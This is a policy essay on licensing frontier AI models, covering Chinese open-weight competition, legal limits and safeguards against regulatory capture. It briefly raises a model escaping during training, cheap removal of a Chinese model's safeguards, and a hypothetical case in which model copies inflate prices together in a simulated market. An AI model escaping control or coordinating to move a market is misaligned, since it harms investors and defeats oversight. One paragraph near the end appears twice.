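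The lead rule limited pollution around American plants but didn't stop anyone from buying lead recovered in Mexico, so recyclers could avoid the rule and keep their customers. A license that covered only training in the United States would leave the same gap. One that also covered sales would be closer to drug regulation, which didn't drive drug companies away but did change where they worked. By 1974, large American companies were running the first human tests of about half their new compounds abroad. AI developers might similarly train or try out models overseas and bring them home for approval. If a model can escape or be stolen during training, Americans would then face much of the risk while their regulators saw less of the work.

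Even less evidence exists on whether licensing would drive researchers abroad. Requiring a license to release a model doesn't stop anyone from studying or building one, so it gives researchers little reason to emigrate. Requiring a license to train one might give them a reason, especially if the agency were slow and they worked at a startup that couldn't wait. Rules about nationality would probably matter more than either requirement. The June directive cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from its best models, and an engineer from India could reasonably take that as a reason to work somewhere else.

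### American companies that use Chinese models

Customers have already begun switching to Chinese models, even without a licensing requirement. The House report, which the Homeland Security Committee produced with the Select Committee on China, examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, all of which used Chinese open-weight models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought replacing one of them could take six months.

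Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. The main gap in a license that applies to sales is that a developer can release a model without selling it. If a foreign company sells access to its model, an agency can block payments or order app stores and cloud companies to drop it. But a company that posts its model as a file anyone can copy has no sales to block, and it may have no office, bank account or employees in the United States.

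Congress could put the duty on the user instead, by forbidding American companies to run an unlicensed frontier model. Thomas's plan works partly this way, by keeping uncertified foreign models off American cloud services. DoorDash would presumably obey such a rule, but the House committee warns that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed," and built into other products whose buyers never learn where it came from, so an honest company might break the law without knowing it.

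Criminals would ignore such a law, and the committee reports that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model. It also describes attacks on South Korean banks in September and October 2026. According to the public reports it relies on, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. No American license would have prevented those attacks. Licensing American models could still be useful, since the most capable models remain American and closed, but it would hold back a dangerous skill only until a foreign developer published a model that had it.

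The committee's chairmen are Republicans who have campaigned for a harder line on China, and they compare these models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion program to remove. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models later would take years and cost billions. The comparison may be too pessimistic for a company like DoorDash, which estimated six months for one model. Still, the chairmen's explanation for the switch is persuasive because it doesn't depend on fear of China. They say the models were cheap, easy to modify and nearly as good as the best, and that no American developer offered a comparable open-weight model.

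A license could make that last problem worse. If the agency refused to let American developers publish the weights of powerful models, companies that wanted such a model would have to get it from China. In September 2026 Congress was moving in the opposite direction, with a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports. Supporters of a license must either accept that Americans will use foreign open-weight models that no agency has approved, or approve some American ones that they would rather keep closed.

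### What Kimi K3 showed

On July 17, 2026, the Chinese startup Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which rivaled more expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic. AI stocks fell. David Sacks called the model "concerning" and blamed America for "tying itself in knots," partly by pushing for government approval of models, according to Claims Journal. Two weeks earlier, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) had warned that limits on American releases could let Chinese rivals win foreign sales.

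The timing doesn't fit Sacks's explanation. The government first took an American model off the market on June 12, only five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared. Moonshot must have started work long before that, and it would almost certainly have released something similar if Fable had never gone offline. Kimi K3 does show that American developers have close competitors, so a long delay would hurt them.

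The harm from a delay depends on how long it is compared with the lead over Chinese models. If those models are four to seven months behind, as the British institute found for hacking, the 19 days that Fable spent offline used up between 9% and 16% of that lead. A six-to-ten-month review like the FDA's could use up all of it. Opponents of a license are right to worry about this, and supporters should probably accept a firm deadline for decisions.

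Delaying a release needn't delay development, though, because Anthropic could go on training its next model while officials examined the current one. Delay might even slow Chinese developers. The House committee says much of their apparent progress rests on distilling American models through fake accounts. If that's right, they can't start copying a model until it's released. How much of their progress comes from copying is uncertain, and good engineering at Moonshot and DeepSeek surely explains a lot of it.

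The White House also drew a different lesson from Kimi K3 than Sacks did. After the model came out, officials sped up their work on clearer rules, including the Treasury's plan for an independent AI regulator. Competition from China gave them a reason to replace an improvised system with a predictable one.

### China's approval system

China has required something like a license since 2023. In 2022 the government told internet platforms to register their algorithms, and the next year it required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering generative AI to the public. Regulators then began withholding approval until they were satisfied that a model was safe and reflected "core socialist values," which turned the registration rule into a licensing rule. Loesel (2026), who works for a free-market think tank, recounts this history in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's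 AI Playbook* as a warning about what Washington might do.

The assessment mostly concerns the content of a model's answers. A 2024 technical standard requires a company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. China's internet regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. It doesn't publish how many services it rejected or how many companies gave up, so the totals don't show how strict the assessment is.

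The effect on small companies is also unclear. An app that uses a model the regulator has already accepted can go through a simpler registration with a local office, and 159 had done so by March 2025. This spares small companies most of the testing, but gives them a reason to build on an established developer's model instead of training their own. Still, the system didn't shut out every newcomer. Moonshot was founded in 2023, the year the rule took effect, and had a near-frontier model three years later. But nobody can count the startups the system may have deterred.

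Western countries would not be alone in making their developers wait. A Chinese company needs permission to offer a chatbot to the public at home, which an American company did not need in 2025. But China's rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to research or to services offered only abroad. A developer can train a model of any size without this approval, and the approval test has little to do with whether the model could help a hacker in another country. The system therefore does little to slow the part of Chinese AI that worries Americans most.

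American export controls probably slow that part more. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, and they expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. With that handicap, China won't necessarily overtake the United States just because American developers wait a month for approval, though it can follow closely, as it did with Kimi K3.

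The Chinese government might also close some of the open-weight gap itself. The House committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. An American agency can reach a company that has to sign a contract and pay. Neither measure would remove the models that Airbnb and DoorDash have already downloaded.

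### Licensing together with allies

Supporters of a license answer the offshore objection by arguing that friendly governments could license models jointly. A developer that moved from California to London would then face the same tests, and one that left the group would need approval to sell in any member country. The governments could also share the work of testing. The American institute, CAISI, has already tested models with its British counterpart, which has more money.

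The FAA and its European counterpart have a similar agreement to rely on much of each other's work when they certify aircraft, so Airbus doesn't have to go through two complete reviews. The agreement came under strain after the 737 MAX crashes. The Europeans did their own review of the plane and let it fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA had. The second review took extra time, but it gave passengers some protection against an agency that had trusted Boeing too much. A joint AI license could have the same advantage over a purely American one, because OpenAI might have to convince British officials as well as American ones.

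Each member of any such group would be tempted to cheat by attracting developers with quick approvals while the others stayed strict, much as some American states have been lenient with their banks. Britain and Japan are obvious candidates for membership, but a developer looking for somewhere else to train would care more about which countries have the electricity and the chips. That makes Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates at least as important, though neither has an obvious reason to turn away a $38 billion data center.

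Even a perfect agreement among allies wouldn't stop Moonshot or Zhipu from publishing a dangerous model. Stopping them would take an agreement with China, which Dario Amodei has urged the United States to seek. Each country could watch the other's largest training sites from above, as Cottier and Bye did in Inner Mongolia. But they would have to let each other's inspectors inside to learn whether a developer had tested a model properly before publishing its weights.

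## Legal limits and safeguards against capture

Congress can decide how an American license works, though it can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. A carefully written law could include safeguards that remove many of the advantages opponents expect large companies to gain. The Constitution might require some of these safeguards anyway. Others would make the agency slower, less expert or easier to get past.

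### Why Congress would have to act

No federal agency can start licensing frontier models under its existing powers, according to Mark and Scher. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) when it ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a general clause in the Clean Air Act to shift power companies from coal to other sources of energy. AI would almost certainly count as a major question, since private investment in it passed $100 billion in 2024.

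The exact wording of a law has mattered more since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), because judges now decide for themselves what an unclear law means, where they used to accept an agency's reasonable reading. If Congress told an agency to license "dangerous" models without defining the word, a judge could rule that it covered models that help with biological weapons but not models that might crash the stock market. A general license would therefore need a clause that explicitly lets officials act on dangers the law doesn't name.

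Older laws are a poor substitute. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, which helps presidents secure supplies for national defense. Mark and Scher doubt that a law meant to increase supplies can justify holding a model back. The Commerce Department's use of export law in June 2026 raised similar doubts.

### If a model counts as speech

A developer could also challenge a licensing requirement under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not weights, which only a machine can use. They think courts would likely protect a chatbot's answers as the user's speech. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on any of these questions.

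The closest precedent is a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who needed an export license to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. A federal appeals court sided with him in 1999, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for deciding on applications. The court later withdrew its opinion, so the ruling is not binding, but it shows the kind of legal objections a careless licensing law would face.

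Mark and Scher say that if an AI license does restrict speech, the law must provide clear standards, a prompt decision, and court review, and must require the government to justify a refusal. These requirements come from cases about film censors and city permits. A court might waive them if it thought the safety tests were unrelated to the content of a model's output. But a test of whether a model will give instructions for making a pathogen is plainly about that content, so the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

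Mark and Scher think a narrow licensing rule could survive in court. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. A rule aimed at biological weapons would fit that precedent fairly well. Some judges might find loss of control over AI too speculative, so a license limited to a few well-documented hazards would be safer in court than a general one.

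Most of these constitutional requirements would also make capture harder. The exception is the burden of proof, because supporters want a license so that the developer has to show its model is safe. A law could require the developer to hand over its evidence before the review begins, and require the agency to explain to a judge why that evidence isn't good enough. This works when a model has failed a test, but less well when officials have seen something odd and can't say what harm it might do.

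### Fast rules or public comment

Licensing rules would also take a long time to write. A major rule normally goes through up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review. These steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of this process, and Smith thinks speed may be such an agency's most important quality.

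The slow steps can help guard against capture, however. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, include public comment and White House review among the existing defenses. They cite Steven Croley, whose case studies suggest that public notice helps watchdog groups and journalists most, since large companies can follow an agency's work without it. They also cite Susan Webb Yackee's study of the Department of Transportation, in which comments from state and local officials seemed to offset pressure from business. An agency that could change its tests overnight could respond quickly to a new danger, but it could also change them just as quickly at the private request of Calloway, the fictional large developer.

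A reasonable compromise would let the agency issue an urgent rule immediately, but the rule would lapse after nine months unless the agency had finished the normal rulemaking process.

### Costs and waiting times for newcomers

Of the three routes to entrenchment, the cost of compliance is the easiest to deal with. Exempting small developers removes it for most startups, though not for a company growing into a serious rival. *Certified Safe* suggests subsidies for newcomers and, instead of a single threshold, tiers that run from simple reporting to full review. Suppose compliance costs Pellow, the fictional small developer, $50 million a year. If five incumbents covered half of that through their fees, each would pay only $5 million a year. They would have a reason to lobby against the subsidy, but not a very strong one.

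Public computing could help with a much larger cost. Since January 2024 the National Science Foundation has lent computing power to researchers through a pilot program, with help from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. A licensing agency could similarly give newcomers the computing they need for safety tests, which would be cheap at the $3 million per model assumed in the previous section's budget. But a $500 million training run would cost more than four times as much as running the whole agency, so public computing can't do much to help newcomers train frontier models.

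Because money doesn't fix a slow review, some laws set a deadline and treat an application as approved if officials miss it. This prevents officials who take longer over unfamiliar companies from delaying a newcomer indefinitely. The 1938 drug law worked this way, but officials could restart its 60-day clock by finding an application incomplete, as Frances Kelsey did repeatedly with thalidomide. Officials licensing AI developers could use the same power to protect the public from a bad model or to keep Pellow waiting for a year.

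The median time the FDA took to review a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. *Certified Safe* treats this as a sign that regulators get faster with experience, though the fees and target dates introduced in the 1990s presumably helped. Deadlines can also lead to hasty decisions. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a target date later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed their data.

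Approval by default is a bigger concession than a target date. In the third section's invented example, reviewing a model prevented $3 billion in losses on average and cost $0.4 billion in delays. If one application in 20 reached the deadline and was approved without any review, the public would lose about $150 million per model in protection and save only $20 million in delays. The lost protection would probably be mostly against unforeseen hazards, because hurried examiners would finish the required tests and skip the open-ended ones.

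Congress could apply the default only to models that developers keep on their own computers, since the agency could still order a developer to switch one of those off. Anyone who wanted to publish a model's weights would have to wait for the agency's decision.

Congress could apply the default only to models that developers keep on their own computers, since the agency could still order a developer to shut those models down. Anyone who wanted to publish a model's weights would have to wait for the agency to decide.

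### Standards that incumbents can't write alone

Published criteria make it harder for officials to favor a company quietly, and a rejected applicant can cite them in court. But they don't stop Calloway from writing the criteria, and publishing too much detail can make the tests easier to cheat on. The agency could publish the hazards, the limits and the kinds of evidence it accepts, but keep the test questions secret, as Demis Hassabis has proposed.

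Detailed criteria may also be premature. Schuett and colleagues, who recommend starting with broad duties, assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If that's right, the first few applicants, who will probably be incumbents, will have less certainty than later ones. The risk for newcomers is that those early cases become the standard.

Antitrust review could catch some licensing rules that protect incumbents. From 1970 to 2005, the Justice Department reviewed nuclear plant applications for threats to competition, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made some licenses conditional on large utilities sharing power or transmission lines with small ones. For AI, antitrust officials could review each proposed standard and report every year on how long newcomers waited for licenses compared with incumbents. But they would know little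 about safety and might object to a test simply because only two companies could pass it, so they should probably be able to demand an explanation for a standard but not block it.

### Independence and expertise

Regulators' dependence on the companies is the route to capture that is hardest to block. Moss and Carpenter describe how Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three public health agencies, including the FDA, with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies were more independent of their industries, which Cuéllar attributes partly to their own scientific expertise. This is encouraging, but four agencies are a small sample, and gun dealers have unusually strong allies in Congress.

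An AI agency would struggle to build that expertise. *Certified Safe* reports that only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government. Strict limits on moving between the agency and industry could make recruitment harder. The conflict-of-interest provision in Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework doesn't say how long an official would have to wait before joining a developer. Federal law already bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave, and permanently bars former officials from representing anyone in a specific case they worked on.

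Congress could go further and pay departing engineers to stay out of the industry for a year. The budget in the previous section included 40 engineers at $1 million each. If a quarter of them left every year, the payments would add $10 million to the agency's $111 million budget, which seems affordable. A rule against hiring anyone from OpenAI or Google would hurt the agency much more by depriving it of knowledge, since few other people have trained a frontier model.

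Splitting the work between two agencies is another way to resist capture, because a company would have to win over both. But Moss and Carpenter point out that the split could backfire in a complicated industry. Two agencies with 20 good engineers each might depend more on developers than a single agency with 40 would.

The source of an agency's money also matters. Fees from companies supplied $2.4 billion of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024. An AI agency funded this way might worry about upsetting its few large payers. The Tobin Project's *Preventing Capture*, from the research group behind Carpenter and Moss's book, recommends an autonomous budget as one way to protect an agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has one, drawn from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But money that neither Congress nor the industry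 controls is little use if the president doesn't want the agency to work. In February 2025, the bureau's acting director declined its next payment.

An independent board has the same weakness. Its members might resist pressure from Calloway, especially if most have no ties to the industry, as on the board of a FINRA-style body. But in May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep two members of independent boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, so a fixed term may not protect anyone from the White House. Politics clearly affects enforcement. In another of the case studies, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees changed how strictly officials enforced mine safety rules, an effect beyond the industry's own influence.

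Congress can also cause the problem by giving an agency conflicting jobs. Christopher Carrigan studied the Minerals Management Service, the offshore drilling regulator that many people accused of capture after the 2010 Gulf oil spill. He found that some of the pressure to favor industry came from voters and legislators, who had given the agency potentially incompatible aims. An AI agency would be in a similar position if Congress told it both to keep models safe and to help American developers beat China.

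### Outside challengers, courts and expiry dates

A license hearing would normally involve a company that badly wants approval and officials who depend on that company for information. Nobody would speak for the people a dangerous model might harm. In *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs*, Daniel Schwarcz describes two ways to provide that representation. A government can set up an independent office to argue for the public, or it can support private groups that do so, for example by paying their costs.

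Texas has had an office of the first kind for insurance since 1991. The Office of Public Insurance Counsel reviews rates and policies, can file formal objections and can join rate hearings as a party. The office estimates in its *Agency Strategic Plan* (2024) that its rate reviews in a recent two-year period saved consumers almost $23 for every dollar the state gave it for that work, or roughly $18 million a year. The office has an obvious interest in reporting a high figure, and cheaper insurance is much easier to measure than a disaster that didn't happen. Still, this is some of the most concrete evidence that an outside challenger can make a difference.

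The Texas office also shows how such a safeguard can be weakened. A fee of 5.7 cents on certain insurance policies pays for its regulatory work, but in that period the legislature gave it only 24% of the money, and later 39%. In 2008 the staff of a state commission that periodically reviews whether agencies should continue to exist recommended abolishing the office as an independent agency, but the commission declined, Claims Journal (2008) reported.

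That episode shows a risk of expiry dates, since each renewal gives companies a chance to weaken the rules. But expiry dates also give Congress a chance to end a license that protects incumbents without making anyone safer. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing program would have ended after seven years. A safer design would make Congress vote on the license after five years, using the figures on newcomers' waiting times, but keep the rules in force if Congress did nothing.

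An AI advocate would need staff with security clearances and access to the models. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that testing a frontier model could produce findings that are themselves national security secrets, so the agency couldn't always publish its reasons. The law should also distinguish the advocate from competitors. When the Civil Aeronautics Board let existing airlines object to new ones, the incumbents used their right to be heard against potential rivals.

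Courts offer more help against an agency that is too strict than against one that is too lax. Pellow can sue if officials refuse its model, but people later harmed by a model that officials wrongly approved may have no right to sue. Giving the advocate a right to appeal would partly correct this imbalance. Even then, a lawsuit could easily outlast a model's commercial life unless Congress also set a deadline for the judge.

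It is uncertain how much protection these measures would provide. Carpenter and Moss themselves present it as a hypothesis that capture can be prevented, and several of the safeguards in their book, such as officials assigned to argue against their own agency's view, are proposals with little track record.

### An application under such a law

In a hypothetical example, Congress passes a law with most of these safeguards. The law names four hazards and covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year. Pellow, a fictional developer, now spends $1.2 billion a year, has trained its first frontier model, and wants to sell access to it without publishing the weights.

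Pellow files its test results and safety argument. Because Pellow is a first-time applicant, the agency gives it $3 million of computing for further tests and an adviser who takes no part in the decision. On day 7 the staff ask for some missing security records, which the law lets them do only once. Pellow sends the records on day 14, and the 60-day clock starts. If the agency hasn't decided by day 74, Pellow can release the model.

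By day 45 the model has met the published limits for all four hazards. But in a simulated stock market, examiners have seen copies of the model push up prices together without being told to. The law doesn't name market manipulation, so the staff can't refuse the license because of it. The law does let the board extend the deadline once, by 30 days, and impose temporary conditions if it publishes its reasons. The board votes to do so.

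Calloway sends a long letter arguing that Pellow's model is unsafe, but the agency's engineers fail to reproduce most of Calloway's results. As a rival, Calloway can submit evidence but can't take part in the hearing. The public advocate repeats the stock market experiment, gets the same result as the examiners and asks for a ban on automated trading. Pellow replies that the behavior appears only in an artificial setting.

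On day 88 the board grants the license but forbids customers to use the model for automated trading for six months, or until Pellow fixes the problem. Pellow could ask a judge to lift the condition, and the board would have to justify it within two weeks. Pellow decides that the business of a few trading firms isn't worth going to court over.

During those 88 days Pellow spent about $290 million, some of it on its next model. Calloway, whose models the examiners know well, might have had its license by day 60. That four-week gap is much better for Pellow than the six months in the earlier example based on drug approvals. But Calloway could have kept selling its old models while it waited, and Pellow had no frontier model to sell.

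The case would have been harder if Pellow had wanted to publish the weights. Pellow couldn't have released the model by default on day 74, and a ban on automated trading would have had little effect once anyone could download the weights. The board would have had to allow the release or ask a judge to uphold a refusal based on one strange result in a simulation.
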